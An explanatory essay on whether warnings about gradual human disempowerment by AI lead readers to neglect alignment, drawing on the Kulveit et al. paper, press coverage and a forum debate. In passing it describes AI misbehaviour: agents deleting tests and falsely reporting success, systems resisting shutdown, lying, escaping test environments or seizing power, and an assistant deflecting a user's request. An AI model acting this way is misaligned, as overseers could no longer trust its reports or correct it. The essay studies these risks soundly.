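# Does Writing About Gradual Human Disempowerment Lead Readers to Neglect AI Alignment?

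## The two risks and the worry about emphasis

Gradual disempowerment is a lasting loss of human influence as AI replaces people step by step in the economy, the state and culture, without AI systems coordinating to seize power. AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Researchers who warn of gradual disempowerment usually add that alignment would not be enough to prevent it, often by saying that humans may lose control even if alignment is solved.

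Taken literally, that sentence implies nothing about whether anyone has solved alignment or ever will. Someone who says "Even if the brakes work, the car may slide off the ice" isn't claiming that the brakes work. But people do not always read conditionals literally, and someone who sees this one often enough may come to assume that alignment has been or will be solved. The question is whether readers do make this assumption, and whether alignment gets less concern, money or work as a result.

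The audience is no longer only specialists. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* for people who already knew the debate about AI risk. By October 2026, the general public could read about the idea in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, whose headline adds that the scenario may be "the hardest to stop". Many of those readers probably had no prior view on how alignment research was going.

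### Alignment, takeover and concentrated power

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to fix a program that fails its tests. An aligned agent repairs the program, while a misaligned one might delete the tests and report that everything passes. Alignment in this sense means doing what the developer or user intended, whether or not that intention was good.

The simplest case is single-single alignment, in which one AI system is aligned with one person or organisation. A purchasing agent meets that standard if it buys what its firm wants at a price the firm accepts. The standard doesn't cover what happens when a million firms each run such an agent and the agents deal mostly with one another. A small-scale example of such interaction is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the automated trading systems of competing firms together produced a collapse that nobody had planned.

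"Solved" is also ambiguous. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the first essay of a series on the alignment problem, considers it solved once somebody has built superintelligent AI agents (far better than any human expert at almost every cognitive task), can safely use their main abilities, and has avoided a loss of control. The solution need not last or work for still more capable systems, and a less careful rival could still cause a disaster the following year. Carlsmith grants that solving the problem in this sense isn't "enough on its own", especially under competitive pressure, but says it is worth doing regardless. So the "even if" clause could mean that one laboratory has succeeded with one generation of systems, or that the problem has been fixed permanently. The warning is much more surprising if the fix is permanent.

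Much alignment research aims to prevent AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems seize control against human wishes. Carlsmith lists behaviour that could lead to takeover, such as resisting shutdown, lying about safety-relevant facts, manipulating training and escaping the environment in which an AI operates. In his terms, an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in these ways and neither its user nor its designer intended it to. Many rogue systems with different aims could end up with all the power without conspiring, even while they fought and traded among themselves. The definition excludes voluntary transfers of power. If a dictator puts an AI general in charge of the army and it invades a neighbour as the dictator wished, it has not gone rogue, but it has if it refuses to hand the army back.

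The obedient general is also an example of power concentration, in which a few people hold nearly all power. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) discusses the extreme case, a monopoly on aligned artificial general intelligence powerful enough to dominate humanity. Whoever held it could take control of everyone else however they liked, and better alignment would only make the AI more dependable for them. Gradual disempowerment is different because people in general lose power. Kulveit and colleagues note that economic debate has mostly focused on AI concentrating power in a small group of humans, and they ask readers to consider that much of the power may pass to AI systems instead.

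"Loss of control" can refer to either outcome. Carlsmith reserves the phrase for rogue AI, while Kulveit and colleagues write of humans losing control of their own civilisation with no rogue system involved. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) sets their work beside that of Bales, who describes three ways a takeover could disempower people: AI systems might exercise power over them, undermine their power to get what they want, or play the key role in determining humanity's future. The third sounds a lot like gradual disempowerment, although Bales is writing about takeover. Someone who knows only Carlsmith's usage could reasonably be puzzled by the claim that humans may lose control "even if alignment is solved", since alignment was supposed to prevent that loss.

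### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for both machines and societies. Societal alignment is the degree to which economies, states and cultures produce what people want. In their example, a customer in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas, mostly looking after their own interests, keep a long chain of production running. They do it because the customer has money, and the customer has money mainly because he or she can do useful work.

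The argument starts from that last link. Societies serve people in large part because they need people's labour and thought. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%, so people drive most of the economy as workers and buyers. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a totalitarian government has to staff its security forces with people, who may refuse an order. In rentier states, the government can live on oil revenue instead of taxes, so it has less reason to listen to its citizens. If AI did most work better and more cheaply, firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that did not, and states that kept them would fall behind their rivals. Income would stop flowing mainly to workers, tax revenue would come from AI profits, and strikes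 and protests would lose their force. Companies that gained from the change could spend their new wealth on lobbying and on shaping opinion, which would make it harder to use the state or culture to repair the economy. In the end, people could no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes.

Gradual disempowerment does not require any AI system to disobey anyone. It can happen when AI gives a firm the cheaper labour it wanted and a ministry the faster administration it wanted. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard methods for aligning individual systems as "not sufficient", which is a claim about what alignment can achieve, not about how far researchers have got with it.

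People in such a world might live well, at least for a time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes humans who remain numerous and prosperous, and who may keep their formal authority, while their effective influence disappears. For the disempowerment to be permanent, it adds, people must also have lost every realistic means of getting their influence back. A parliament that follows an AI adviser's recommendations this year but could dismiss the adviser next year has not been permanently disempowered. The argument has critics, including *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. Whether or not the argument is correct, it could change what readers think about alignment if it is persuasive enough.

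### What a reader might do with the warning

A reader might infer that alignment is solved, infer that it is unimportant, or move money or work away from it. The word "distraction" can cover all three, but any one can happen without the others, and each requires different evidence.

The belief that alignment is solved is a claim about the state of a technical field, and in late 2026 it is wrong. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects that better grading of AI systems in training, and fixes for "reward hacks" (tricks by which a system scores well without doing the task), will help for the next few model generations. But he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Someone could wrongly believe that alignment is solved and still think it enormously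 important. The belief also might not change anyone's work.

The best evidence for this effect would come from an experiment. Researchers would give one group a text about gradual disempowerment and another group the same text without its "even if alignment is solved" clause, then ask both how likely developers are to succeed at making AI do what they intend. Readers' own summaries of the text would also help. Finding someone who has read about gradual disempowerment and thinks alignment is solved would be much weaker evidence, because that person may have got the idea from using a well-behaved chatbot.

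Judging alignment unimportant is a matter of priorities and doesn't require optimism about the technical problem. A reader may think that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence and also that economic competition will settle humanity's future either way. Some milder positions can look similar. The writer Gus Skorburg is most worried about the rebuilding of human work around AI, "not a rebellion". The reason given in *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) is that today's AI agents are far more capable than they are reliable, and that this gap protects against a sudden takeover for now. This view puts the slow harm first without treating alignment as solved, and because it relies on agents failing often, it gives little reason for confidence that they do what people want.

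Having people rank AI risks would be a poor way to measure whether reading makes them neglect alignment, because one risk must move down whenever another moves up, even if they have become more worried about both. It would be better to have them rate the importance of alignment on its own, before and after reading.

Alignment would still matter even if it were not enough, and the gradual scenario helps to show why. Carlsmith points out that rogue behaviour is more effective when people have already handed power to AI systems voluntarily. AI systems can sabotage a laboratory's security more easily if they already do most of the security work, and they can coerce people more easily if they already run the police. A society some way into gradual disempowerment would therefore depend more on alignment than one that had kept people in those jobs.

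People can move money or work away from alignment without misreading the warning. A funder can believe that alignment is unsolved and vital, and still give the next grant to research on gradual disempowerment because fewer people are working on it. Whether that is wise depends on what the extra grant would have achieved in each field. Most people who do misread the warning will have no grants or research careers to redirect, so even a widespread misreading could leave budgets unchanged.

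Evidence that writing about disempowerment draws effort away from alignment would be changes in grants, hiring and researchers' choices of project, with some reason to think the writing caused them. A new funder or an alarming new model could cause the same changes. Growth in disempowerment research does not by itself show a loss for alignment either, since new people and money can enter the field. If the total amount of research doubles, alignment work may grow even as its share falls.

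### Near-term alignment and immediate harms

The claim that attention to one AI risk reduces concern or effort for another is often called the distraction hypothesis. Most of the published evidence on it, including the main survey experiments, concerns immediate harms from AI in use today, such as bias, misinformation and job loss. Immediate harms are distinct from near-term alignment work, which is research on making current and soon-expected AI systems follow intentions, stay honest and not seek power.

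Immediate harms from AI and alignment problems can occur separately. A propagandist who asks a chatbot for a thousand false news stories, and gets them, has caused immediate harm with a system that did what its user intended. A company that replaces its call centre with AI puts people out of work even if the software works flawlessly. A laboratory may also catch a model trying to copy itself out of a test environment before anyone outside is affected, which is an alignment problem that has not yet harmed anyone. Some cases are both, as when an agent deletes a customer's files and then lies about it.

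Evidence about distraction from immediate harms transfers poorly to distraction from alignment. If people who read about human extinction remain just as worried about biased hiring software, that is not direct evidence that people who read about gradual disempowerment remain as worried about AI systems that deceive their developers. Job loss complicates the comparison further because it is both an immediate harm and an early step in the gradual disempowerment argument. The same article might well raise a reader's concern about jobs while lowering concern about alignment, and a study that measured only concern about jobs would miss the distraction.

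The labels "near-term" and "long-term" are shaky because they depend on a forecast. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation that Patel hosted in late November 2026, the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed about the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo above 50%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, whereas Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Preparing to align a superintelligence is urgent near-term work on Kokotajlo's forecast but could take up half a career on Erdil's.

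Forecasts also change. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but by mid-November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Gradual disempowerment is no easier to date. Its final stage may be decades off, but people have already delegated some trading, logistics and product recommendations to automated systems. If asked in a survey how much attention "long-term AI risks" deserve, Erdil and Kokotajlo could give different answers simply because they count different risks as long-term.

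## The wording of the 2025 paper "Gradual Disempowerment"

*Gradual Disempowerment: Systemic Existential Risks from Incremental AI Development* was released in January 2025. Jan Kulveit, of Charles University in Prague, and Raymond Douglas, of Telic Research, contributed equally to the paper, which they wrote with Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud. In July a version appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) as a position paper, a format for arguing a view instead of reporting new experiments.

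The slogan "even if alignment is solved" is not a quotation from the paper. The nearest wording is in the section on remedies, where Kulveit and colleagues write that drift away from human interests can occur "even while each individual AI system successfully follows" its goals. They never write in the main text that anyone has solved alignment or is about to, so readers who come away believing it must have inferred it. We can identify the sentences that make this inference tempting by reading closely, but we can't learn how many readers draw it that way.

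Kulveit and colleagues make their argument in six claims. The first three are that people keep societies serving them both through deliberate choices, in voting and in what they buy, and through their work, and that AI could weaken both kinds of influence. The fourth is that where a system already rewards something bad for people, AI may pursue that reward more effectively than people did. The last two are that problems in one system could spread to others, until people are disempowered and may struggle even to stay alive.

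Most of this would work whether or not AI systems were obedient, so Kulveit and colleagues had little need to take a position on how alignment research was going. They come closest when they warn that close oversight of AI labour may fail because the work will be too fast, large and complex for people to follow. Supervising such systems is one of the central problems of alignment research, so they evidently don't regard it as settled. But the warning appears in the middle of a discussion of who will hold economic power, and someone looking for their view of alignment could easily miss it.

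### One word for machines and societies

In a footnote to the first of the six claims, Kulveit and colleagues define alignment as "the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want" and apply the definition to both AI systems and societies. They add that they don't mean societies satisfy everyone or are just.

Using "alignment" for both AI systems and societal systems suits an argument about AI systems taking over the work of societies, but the paper defines the word in two ways. In the executive summary, aligning individual AI systems means matching them to "their designers' intentions". The footnote's definition is broader and refers to what humans want "individually or collectively". An AI debt collector designed to harass people matches its designer's intentions, but arguably isn't what humans collectively want. An economy has no designer, so only the footnote's definition fits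 it.

Readers who know the word "alignment" only from AI could misread "Gradual Disempowerment". Its first claim describes societal systems as "fairly aligned", and its executive summary describes their alignment with human interests as having been "stable" so far. Readers who miss the word "societal" could take either phrase as reassurance about AI systems.

The double use can also mislead in the opposite direction. The first main section is headed "Misaligned Economy", and a reader who pictures an economy run by AI may conclude that the AI systems in it are misaligned and that better alignment is the solution. Some specialists hold a considered version of that view. The shared word probably confuses people, but it doesn't consistently make them more complacent.

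The conference version makes the double use slightly harder to notice. In the January abstract, Kulveit and colleagues wrote that AI systems might optimise "more aggressively" for outcomes that don't match human preferences. In the July abstract of *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) wrote instead that AI systems may amplify "existing misalignments with human preferences". These are misalignments of economies, states and cultures, but the abstract doesn't define the word, and a machine-learning audience would normally apply it to models.

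### Takeover as the contrast

Both abstracts introduce gradual disempowerment "in contrast to the abrupt takeover scenarios commonly discussed in AI safety". The phrase fairly describes how the two risks differ. Academics also often introduce corrections this way, so a reader could take it to mean that the people discussing takeover have been worrying about the wrong thing.

The executive summary follows the same pattern. It opens with the usual scenario, a relatively sudden loss of control after a jump in capabilities or "a coordinated betrayal". Kulveit and colleagues then write, after a "However", that "even an incremental increase in AI capabilities" poses a substantial risk. "Even" implies that incremental progress is the case in which one would least expect a disaster, so sudden progress remains at least as worrying as before. A reader could take the sentence as a dismissal of takeover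 only by noticing the "However" and missing the "even".

In the introduction, Kulveit and colleagues describe how much work the familiar dangers have already prompted, including methods for keeping AI systems honest and tests for dangerous capabilities. They then present an "alternative scenario". They mean something closer to an additional danger than a competing prediction, since nothing in their argument makes takeover less likely. In an online discussion of the paper, one of them wrote that gradual disempowerment probably increases the risk of takeover, much as a race between developers does, but conceded that the paper doesn't develop the connection very far. Mentioning this connection in the introduction would have made the contrast much harder to misread.

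One sentence of the introduction describes AI advancing "without necessarily any acute jumps in capabilities or apparent alignment". The last word is almost certainly a mistake for "misalignment", because the literal reading, AI that doesn't even look aligned, makes no sense in context. Even with that correction, the meaning depends heavily on two small words. "Necessarily" means that misalignment may be present, although the argument doesn't require it. "Apparent" limits the claim to misalignment that people can see, which leaves room for hidden misalignment, such as a model that behaves well in tests and badly later. A reader who misses both words will think the scenario assumes that AI systems are aligned.

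At least one forum reader imagined a scenario in which the misalignment is hidden. Developers use existing methods, such as training models on people's ratings of their answers, and alignment appears to be easy. AI comes to dominate the economy and politics adapts to a world without human workers, but the alignment was superficial all along. The reader doubted that anyone would solve the real problem in time, and saw the gradual scenario as a reason to worry more about alignment.

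### What "even if" suggests

The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished the literal meaning of a sentence from what a speaker conveys by choosing to say it. In his best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job and mentions only good English and regular attendance. The employer assumes that the teacher is being cooperative, which means giving enough relevant information, and so concludes that the student is bad at philosophy, though the teacher didn't write that. Grice called this extra message an implicature. A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction, which isn't possible with literal meaning. The teacher could add, for instance, that the student is also a brilliant philosopher.

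A reader who sees the sentence "Humans may lose control even if alignment is solved" assumes that the writer has some reason to mention solved alignment. Nobody writes a long paper about an idle possibility, so the reader infers that the writer probably thinks alignment might well be solved. The writer is also an expert who doesn't sound worried about alignment, so the reader concludes that it probably will be solved. The first step is reasonable and the last is a guess, but a person reading quickly wouldn't notice the shift.

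Readers may infer from the warning that alignment is solved, but the warning doesn't entail this. A writer can cancel the implicature without contradiction by adding a short clause, as in "Humans may lose control even if alignment is solved, and at present nobody knows how to solve it."

A better explanation is that the writer mentioned solved alignment because that is when people would expect to be safe. Linguists call "even if" sentences concessive conditionals. An ordinary conditional, such as "If it rains, we'll cancel the match", ties the result to the condition. "Even if it rains, we'll play" means that the match will go ahead whatever the weather. The organiser mentions rain because that is when people would expect the match to be cancelled, and can sensibly do so when the forecast is dry. Likewise, the writer may think that alignment is very unlikely to be solved.

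An "even if" statement also implies that its conclusion holds when the condition isn't met. If a team will play even if it rains, it will certainly play in sunshine. Likewise, if people may lose control even if alignment is solved, they may presumably lose it if alignment is unsolved. A reader who understood both implications would worry about unsolved alignment as well as gradual disempowerment.

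But "even if" is sometimes used loosely to mean "even though". Someone who says "Even if he is my brother, I won't lend him money" is usually talking about a real brother. A hurried reader could take the warning the same way. The paper's own phrase, "even while", is if anything closer to "even though", because "while" normally introduces something that is already happening.

Small changes of wording make the suggestion stronger or weaker. On a podcast from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers, the host Rob Wiblin introduced the paper's claim with the words "even if we manage to solve" the alignment problem. The word "manage" implies that solving it is difficult. The written profile of the problem from 80,000 Hours has a longer, clumsier version, "even if efforts to prevent them from becoming power-seeking or scheming are successful", but it reminds the reader that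 somebody has to make the efforts and that they could fail. "Even with aligned AI" would be shorter than either, but would leave out the difficulty, the effort and the possibility of failure. Another writer's newsletter post, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, removes the suggestion outright with the proviso "if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first".

### "Not sufficient" and "not needed"

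A sentence near the end of the executive summary is the clearest safeguard against reading the paper as a reason to neglect alignment. In it, Kulveit and colleagues "emphasize" that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and that methods of aligning individual AI systems "are not sufficient". Something that isn't sufficient may still be necessary, as a passport is for a traveller who also needs a visa.

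The inference is easier to get wrong with research priorities. Suppose a householder is told that a stronger front-door lock won't keep burglars out, because they come in through the windows. The householder buys window bars and leaves the door as it is, which is sensible only if the door already has a decent lock. In the same way, someone who hears that alignment won't be enough might sensibly spend the next pound on something else, but only if alignment is already in reasonable shape.

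Unfortunately, the phrase "methods of aligning individual AI systems" also sounds as if such methods exist and work. If a seismologist said that methods of predicting earthquakes were not sufficient to protect a city, most people would assume that seismologists could predict earthquakes. Writing "aligning individual AI systems, if anyone learns to do it reliably, would not be sufficient" would avoid the problem. Still, the hint is subtle, and a reader would have to be fairly inattentive to conclude that we can ignore alignment from a sentence saying that alignment is not enough.

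The position of the sentence probably matters more than its grammar. *Position* keeps the caveat for its conference audience, repeating the sentence word for word in the ICML lay summary, but neither abstract includes it. The many readers who stop at the abstract see the contrast with takeover, but not the statement about alignment's limits or any mention of solved alignment. If the abstract misleads them, it does so by making takeover sound like the old theory, not through the "even if" construction.

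Readers who go further may still read little of the paper. One forum critic read the executive summary, found the scenario unlikely, and stopped there. That critic expected alignment to be hard, which is some evidence that people can read the summary without concluding that alignment will be easy. Another commenter, who knew the authors and much of the related work, spent 20 to 30 minutes on the paper and reported that papers of this kind are very easy to misunderstand. Most people who encounter the idea through a news article will have less background knowledge and less patience.

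### A list of remedies that leaves alignment out

In their introduction, Kulveit and colleagues write that the risk would merit "substantially different technical research and policy interventions". They list protecting human influence, estimating how disempowered people have become, and understanding "civilization-scale multi-agent dynamics" (how very large numbers of AI systems, firms and states affect one another). The list does not include making individual AI systems do what people intend.

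Grice's reasoning also applies to lists. If a doctor prescribes rest and physiotherapy for a bad back and doesn't mention painkillers, the patient assumes that painkillers aren't required. But the patient would be wrong to stop taking heart tablets because the doctor didn't mention them. The list in the introduction covers what gradual disempowerment requires in addition to the work under way, which the preceding paragraph describes. Someone who copies only the list into a slide or summary omits that description.

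The section on remedies contains the wording most open to misreading. One sentence begins "Rather than addressing the risk of misaligned AI systems" and then describes a different task, keeping people influential in societies that no longer need them. Because "rather than" usually signals a replacement, the phrase can read out of context as advice to stop working on misalignment and do something else.

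Another sentence begins "Instead of merely(!) aligning a single, powerful AI system". Here "merely" implies that the single system still has to be aligned, along with larger and messier systems, just as a driver who paid for the damage instead of merely apologising also apologised. The exclamation mark in brackets is an insider joke about how absurd the word "merely" is, since Kulveit and colleagues know that aligning a single powerful AI system is one of the hardest problems in their field. A reader new to the subject has no way of knowing this, and a journalist who paraphrases the sentence will probably keep "merely" and drop the exclamation mark.

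"Gradual Disempowerment" also suggests that the social problem "may be a bigger challenge than merely preventing" the more familiar kind of failure. A bigger challenge isn't necessarily a more important one, and the smaller one may still be enormous. The paper's closing sentence is better worded. It says that humanity's future depends "not only" on preventing AI systems from pursuing hostile goals "but also" on keeping society under human guidance. The same construction at the start of the section on remedies would have left less to argue about.

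One forum reader complained that the list of proposed remedies omits alignment. The reader argued that the remedies mostly try to keep people involved in decisions, which would achieve little if powerful and fundamentally misaligned AI systems were otherwise in charge. So a reader can take the omission as an oversight rather than a sign that the field has finished with alignment. However, this reader already knew the subject well and knew what to look for.

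The name of the risk may also influence which remedies come to mind. In a comment on the forum post *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, a reader who shared many of the author's worries preferred to call them "human safety problems", because the two labels "make salient very different types of solutions/approaches". "Human safety" suggests studying why people behave unsafely and helping them to stop, while "disempowerment" suggests protecting votes, wages and institutions. Neither label brings to mind testing whether a model is lying, so someone who learned about AI risk only under these names might not think of it.

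### How soon "gradual" sounds

Another forum reader had already had almost the same idea and was delighted with the paper, but disliked the title. This reader was willing to bet that most people would take "gradual disempowerment" to mean something that might take many decades or longer. Given how fast AI capabilities were improving, the reader thought disempowerment could take anywhere from a few months to less than ten years.

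Kulveit and colleagues use "incremental" to describe the size of the steps. Capabilities don't have to jump all at once, but a long series of small improvements can still happen quickly if each takes a week. The executive summary says that decision-makers "will soon face pressures" to reduce human involvement. Kulveit and colleagues also expect some effects to arrive before the technology does. If students think AI will soon translate better than people, they stop training as translators. Firms stop paying for the training too, the supply of human translators shrinks, and using AI becomes harder to avoid.

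A name that makes gradual disempowerment sound distant could either increase or reduce concern about alignment. A reader who expects gradual disempowerment only in the second half of the century has a good reason to deal with misaligned AI systems first. But a reader might also generalise from the name and decide that AI danger as a whole develops slowly, so that researchers have decades to learn how to align AI. Someone could make this mistake about timing while fully aware that alignment is unsolved. It would do most harm to near-term alignment work, whose main justification is that capable systems are arriving now.

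No one seems to have tested how ordinary readers understand the word "gradual", so the idea that it makes the danger sound further off than takeover is still a guess. At least one public retelling of the argument made the gradual danger sound closer instead.

### Press reports and commentary

That retelling began in May, when Duvenaud (2025), one of the paper's authors, introduced the argument to readers of the *Guardian Weekly* in *Will AI make us obsolete?* The article opens by observing that "most big AI labs have a team" working out how rogue AI systems might escape supervision or secretly collude. It then describes "a more mundane way we could lose control of civilisation", which is to become obsolete. Duvenaud adds that this wouldn't require any plots and is what happens by default if AI and robotics keep improving.

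All of this could be true while alignment remains unsolved. Assigning a team to a problem is far from solving it, and one team per company is not many people. But the opening gives a general reader two reasons to worry less about rogue AI: specialists are working on it, and gradual disempowerment could occur without anything unusual happening. A reader would need some background to realize that the specialists might fail.

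*Are humans becoming obsolete?*, from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, then summarised the article. Duvenaud holds a chair at the institute, so this was a friendly account. The article had said that the labs each have a team, but in the summary they "race to prevent rogue takeovers". The mundane way in which people *could* lose control became "a subtler, more immediate danger" that "is unfolding". These changes make rogue AI look like a problem that plenty of people are working on, and gradual disempowerment look like the one that is actually happening. The summary doesn't say that takeover is unlikely or that alignment is solved, but it ranks the two dangers by urgency, which Duvenaud's opening had not done.

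An entry in the You On AI Encyclopedia, an online reference site of no particular authority, goes further and credits Kulveit and colleagues with the view that the most consequential risks from AI "are not the dramatic scenarios of rogue superintelligence". The main text of the paper contains no such ranking. The closest passage is the remark about a bigger challenge, which concerns difficulty rather than consequences. This is the clearest misreading among these accounts, because a person who trusted the entry would believe that six AI researchers had looked at rogue AI and judged it the lesser problem. Even so, the mistake is about the relative importance of the risks, and the entry would be just as wrong if everyone knew that alignment was unsolved.

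A newsletter essay, *Noah, AI and Gradual Disempowerment*, says the paper "challenges the assumption that AI risk is a matter of sudden catastrophe". This could mean that sudden catastrophe isn't the only danger, which is what Kulveit and colleagues think, or that the danger is something else. The essay then offers "a more insidious alternative" and raises the possibility that a slow surrender of influence wears people down "instead" of a coup. It repeats the paper's ambiguous use of "alternative", and most of its readers will probably take the word to mean that gradual disempowerment replaces sudden catastrophe as the danger.

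Other writers repeated the contrast but not the ranking. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, called gradual disempowerment a "lesser-known existential risk" and reported that it "differs from commonly discussed scenarios" in which AI systems suddenly take control. This description adds gradual disempowerment to the better-known risks without displacing them. Petr Jedlička's scholarly critique *Why do we need social singularity?* presents the hypothesis as gradual disempowerment "rather than sudden large-scale AI takeover events", repeating the wording that looked so risky in "Gradual Disempowerment". Yet Jedlička still counts alignment issues among the points at which AI development could turn dangerous.

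These few accounts don't show how the average reader interprets the paper. None of them states that alignment is solved. Where they differ from the paper, they present takeover as less urgent, less important or less current than Kulveit and colleagues do. That could still draw attention away from alignment, since preventing takeover is a large part of what alignment research is for.

Something similar may have happened to an earlier argument about slow failure. In 2019 Paul Christiano described ways AI could go badly wrong without a single powerful system surprising its creators. One researcher, writing on a forum, believes that Christiano worded the scenario to play down things like robot armies, and that the news site Vox then misread it and played them down further. Kulveit and colleagues may also have simplified the essay. A forum reader objected to their paper's claim that Christiano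 argued sudden disempowerment is unlikely. The reader pointed out that one of Christiano's scenarios ends with a sudden takeover by AI systems that everyone already knows are extremely powerful.

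## The dispute over whether solving alignment would be enough

When Kulveit and colleagues shared their paper on a forum for alignment researchers, several readers disputed its claim that aligning individual AI systems would not be enough. They thought it would be enough, or nearly enough. Both sides had to assume for the sake of argument that alignment had been solved, so the exchange is a useful place to look for people who come to believe that assumption. But most of the participants were specialists with settled opinions about alignment, and they were probably harder to mislead than readers of a magazine article.

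### Aligned AI as agent and adviser

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted that gradual disempowerment was plausible if developers solved single-single alignment with a minimal "alignment tax", the extra cost of building and running an aligned system instead of one that is merely capable. A low tax matters because if aligned AI were twice as expensive, careful firms would lose business to careless ones and the solution might go mostly unused.

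Greenblatt hadn't read the paper in detail. Krueger, one of its authors, thought it "a bit sad" that Greenblatt's comment was so popular when it gave opinions without arguments, and Greenblatt agreed. Duvenaud was more welcoming, and wrote that Greenblatt had raised an obvious objection that the paper didn't directly address. Greenblatt then gave the arguments in further comments.

One argument starts from the fact that people own nearly all capital today. If every owner had an AI that faithfully represented their interests, cheaply and in fine detail, that AI could invest, bargain and lobby as well as any AI that no one controls. Owners should then keep roughly the share of wealth and influence they began with. The argument rests on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that people with equally capable aligned AI could copy whatever an unaligned AI could do to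 gain influence.

The copying isn't perfect, because people also want to spend their money. In Christiano's example, an unaligned AI holds 1% of the world's resources and devotes all of it to influencing the long-term future, while people hold the other 99% and devote a tenth of their share to it. The AI then accounts for about 9% of the total effort (1 / 10.9). People lose some influence over the future, but the loss happens only once and they keep the rest.

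Greenblatt's other main argument was that before changing how a company or a government works, people could ask an aligned AI what would happen, and do something else if the answer was that everyone would end up powerless. Greenblatt expected shareholders, board members and politicians to protect their own power for selfish reasons, and thought this would be enough to leave some humans in charge, even if they didn't cooperate. Handing decisions over to AI was fine on this view, since what matters is who ultimately gets to spend the profits.

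Greenblatt still worried about people using AI to grab power, and thought it quite plausible that more than half of humanity would die in conflicts during a very fast transition, even without misalignment. His objection was only that some people would remain in control afterwards.

Another commenter tested the argument by imagining two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. One employs a person for $5,000 and five AI workers with the rest, while its rival employs ten AI workers. The rival produces more, cuts its prices and drives the first company out of business, however loyal everyone's AI is. Greenblatt replied that this shows people losing their jobs, which nobody had disputed, and that keeping them alive would be cheap because feeding all of humanity costs around 1% of world output. The commenter accepted that most people might lose control while a few kept it, but asked how long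 that would last if countries competed in the same way, since a country that supported its whole population could lose to one that spent everything on power.

### Whom the AI is aligned to

Kulveit's main reply was that companies, ministries and other organisations, rather than individuals, develop and deploy most AI, and that these organisations tend to preserve themselves. If developers align AI to them, people could lose influence, because the organisations serve people less well than they seem to.

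Greenblatt agreed that aligning every AI to something like a charity's mission would lead to trouble, but expected the people running organisations to be too savvy to give away their own power this way. Kulveit thought Greenblatt overestimated their power, because even chief executives and prime ministers spend much of their time serving the institutions they lead, often without noticing, and receive status and money in return.

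Kulveit also imagined how the advice might go, with a polite, honest AI telling someone that society is on a path to disempowerment and that only a massive reform of government can prevent it. The AI then explains that it can't advise on destabilising the government, which would be illegal and would get them both into trouble, and offers some mental health advice instead. The AI behaves exactly as its developers wanted, but it doesn't give the person the help they asked for.

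Greenblatt and Kulveit were partly talking about different things. Single-single alignment covers an AI aligned with one person or one organisation, and Greenblatt was mostly thinking of people while Kulveit was thinking of organisations. Duvenaud's example of a government that deploys a slightly superhuman AI falls between the two. Some officials want the AI's instructions to put world peace first and others want them to put national interests first, so it gets a confused mix of both. Factions then compete to rewrite the instructions, and the AI ends up promoting the growth of one power structure while everyone else is permanently marginalised. Greenblatt accepted that aligning AI to a target so badly at odds with humanity's interests could cause an existential catastrophe.

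So even Greenblatt thought solving alignment would be enough only if AI were aligned with people who would use it to protect their own interests. A slogan such as "even if alignment is solved" doesn't specify whose intentions the AI follows, and readers will probably assume it follows their own, or everybody's.

### What "solved" would have to mean

Krueger's longest reply began with three points. Krueger disagreed that alignment would solve the problem of gradual disempowerment. Krueger added that even if it would, the problem would still matter, "since we can't assume alignment will be solved". Krueger also wasn't sure what people meant by saying that alignment was solved.

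Krueger's remark that we can't assume a solution is the clearest statement in the exchange that an author of the paper regards alignment as an open problem. Krueger also used that uncertainty to defend research on gradual disempowerment. If good alignment would prevent both dangers, failing to achieve it would leave people exposed to both. A reader of the comment could hardly conclude that Krueger thought alignment was under control, but it was deep in a comment thread, and most people who encounter the paper will never see it.

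Krueger took "solved" to mean that developers can easily make an AI do what its user intends. An AI that follows its user's intentions perfectly could still offer to build a more powerful successor that would help the user beat a rival but has only a 90% chance of being aligned. The user might well accept, and alignment could then be lost. If the user accepted seven such offers, the chance that every successor was aligned would be 0.9^7, or about 48%.

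Krueger was more interested in the realistic case, in which alignment is partly solved and people can get better performance by accepting less safety. It would be irresponsible to trust even a perfectly aligned AI without strong evidence that it was aligned. Krueger expected such evidence to be extremely costly, so companies that skipped the checks would get ahead.

Krueger illustrated the pressure with two teams of humans and AI systems, A and B. The humans start in charge of both teams, and after a week only the more powerful team survives. The humans in A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The humans in B ask for the same thing, on condition that they stay in charge. Krueger predicted that A would win and that its humans would no longer be in charge.

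Greenblatt thought the humans in B had asked for the wrong thing. They could ask their AI to make *them* as powerful as possible in the long run, and put it in charge of everything in the meantime. If alignment is solved, B's AI can compete just as ruthlessly as A's, use a tiny fraction of its resources to keep the humans alive, and defer to them later about what to do with what it has won. B's chance of winning would stay close to 50%.

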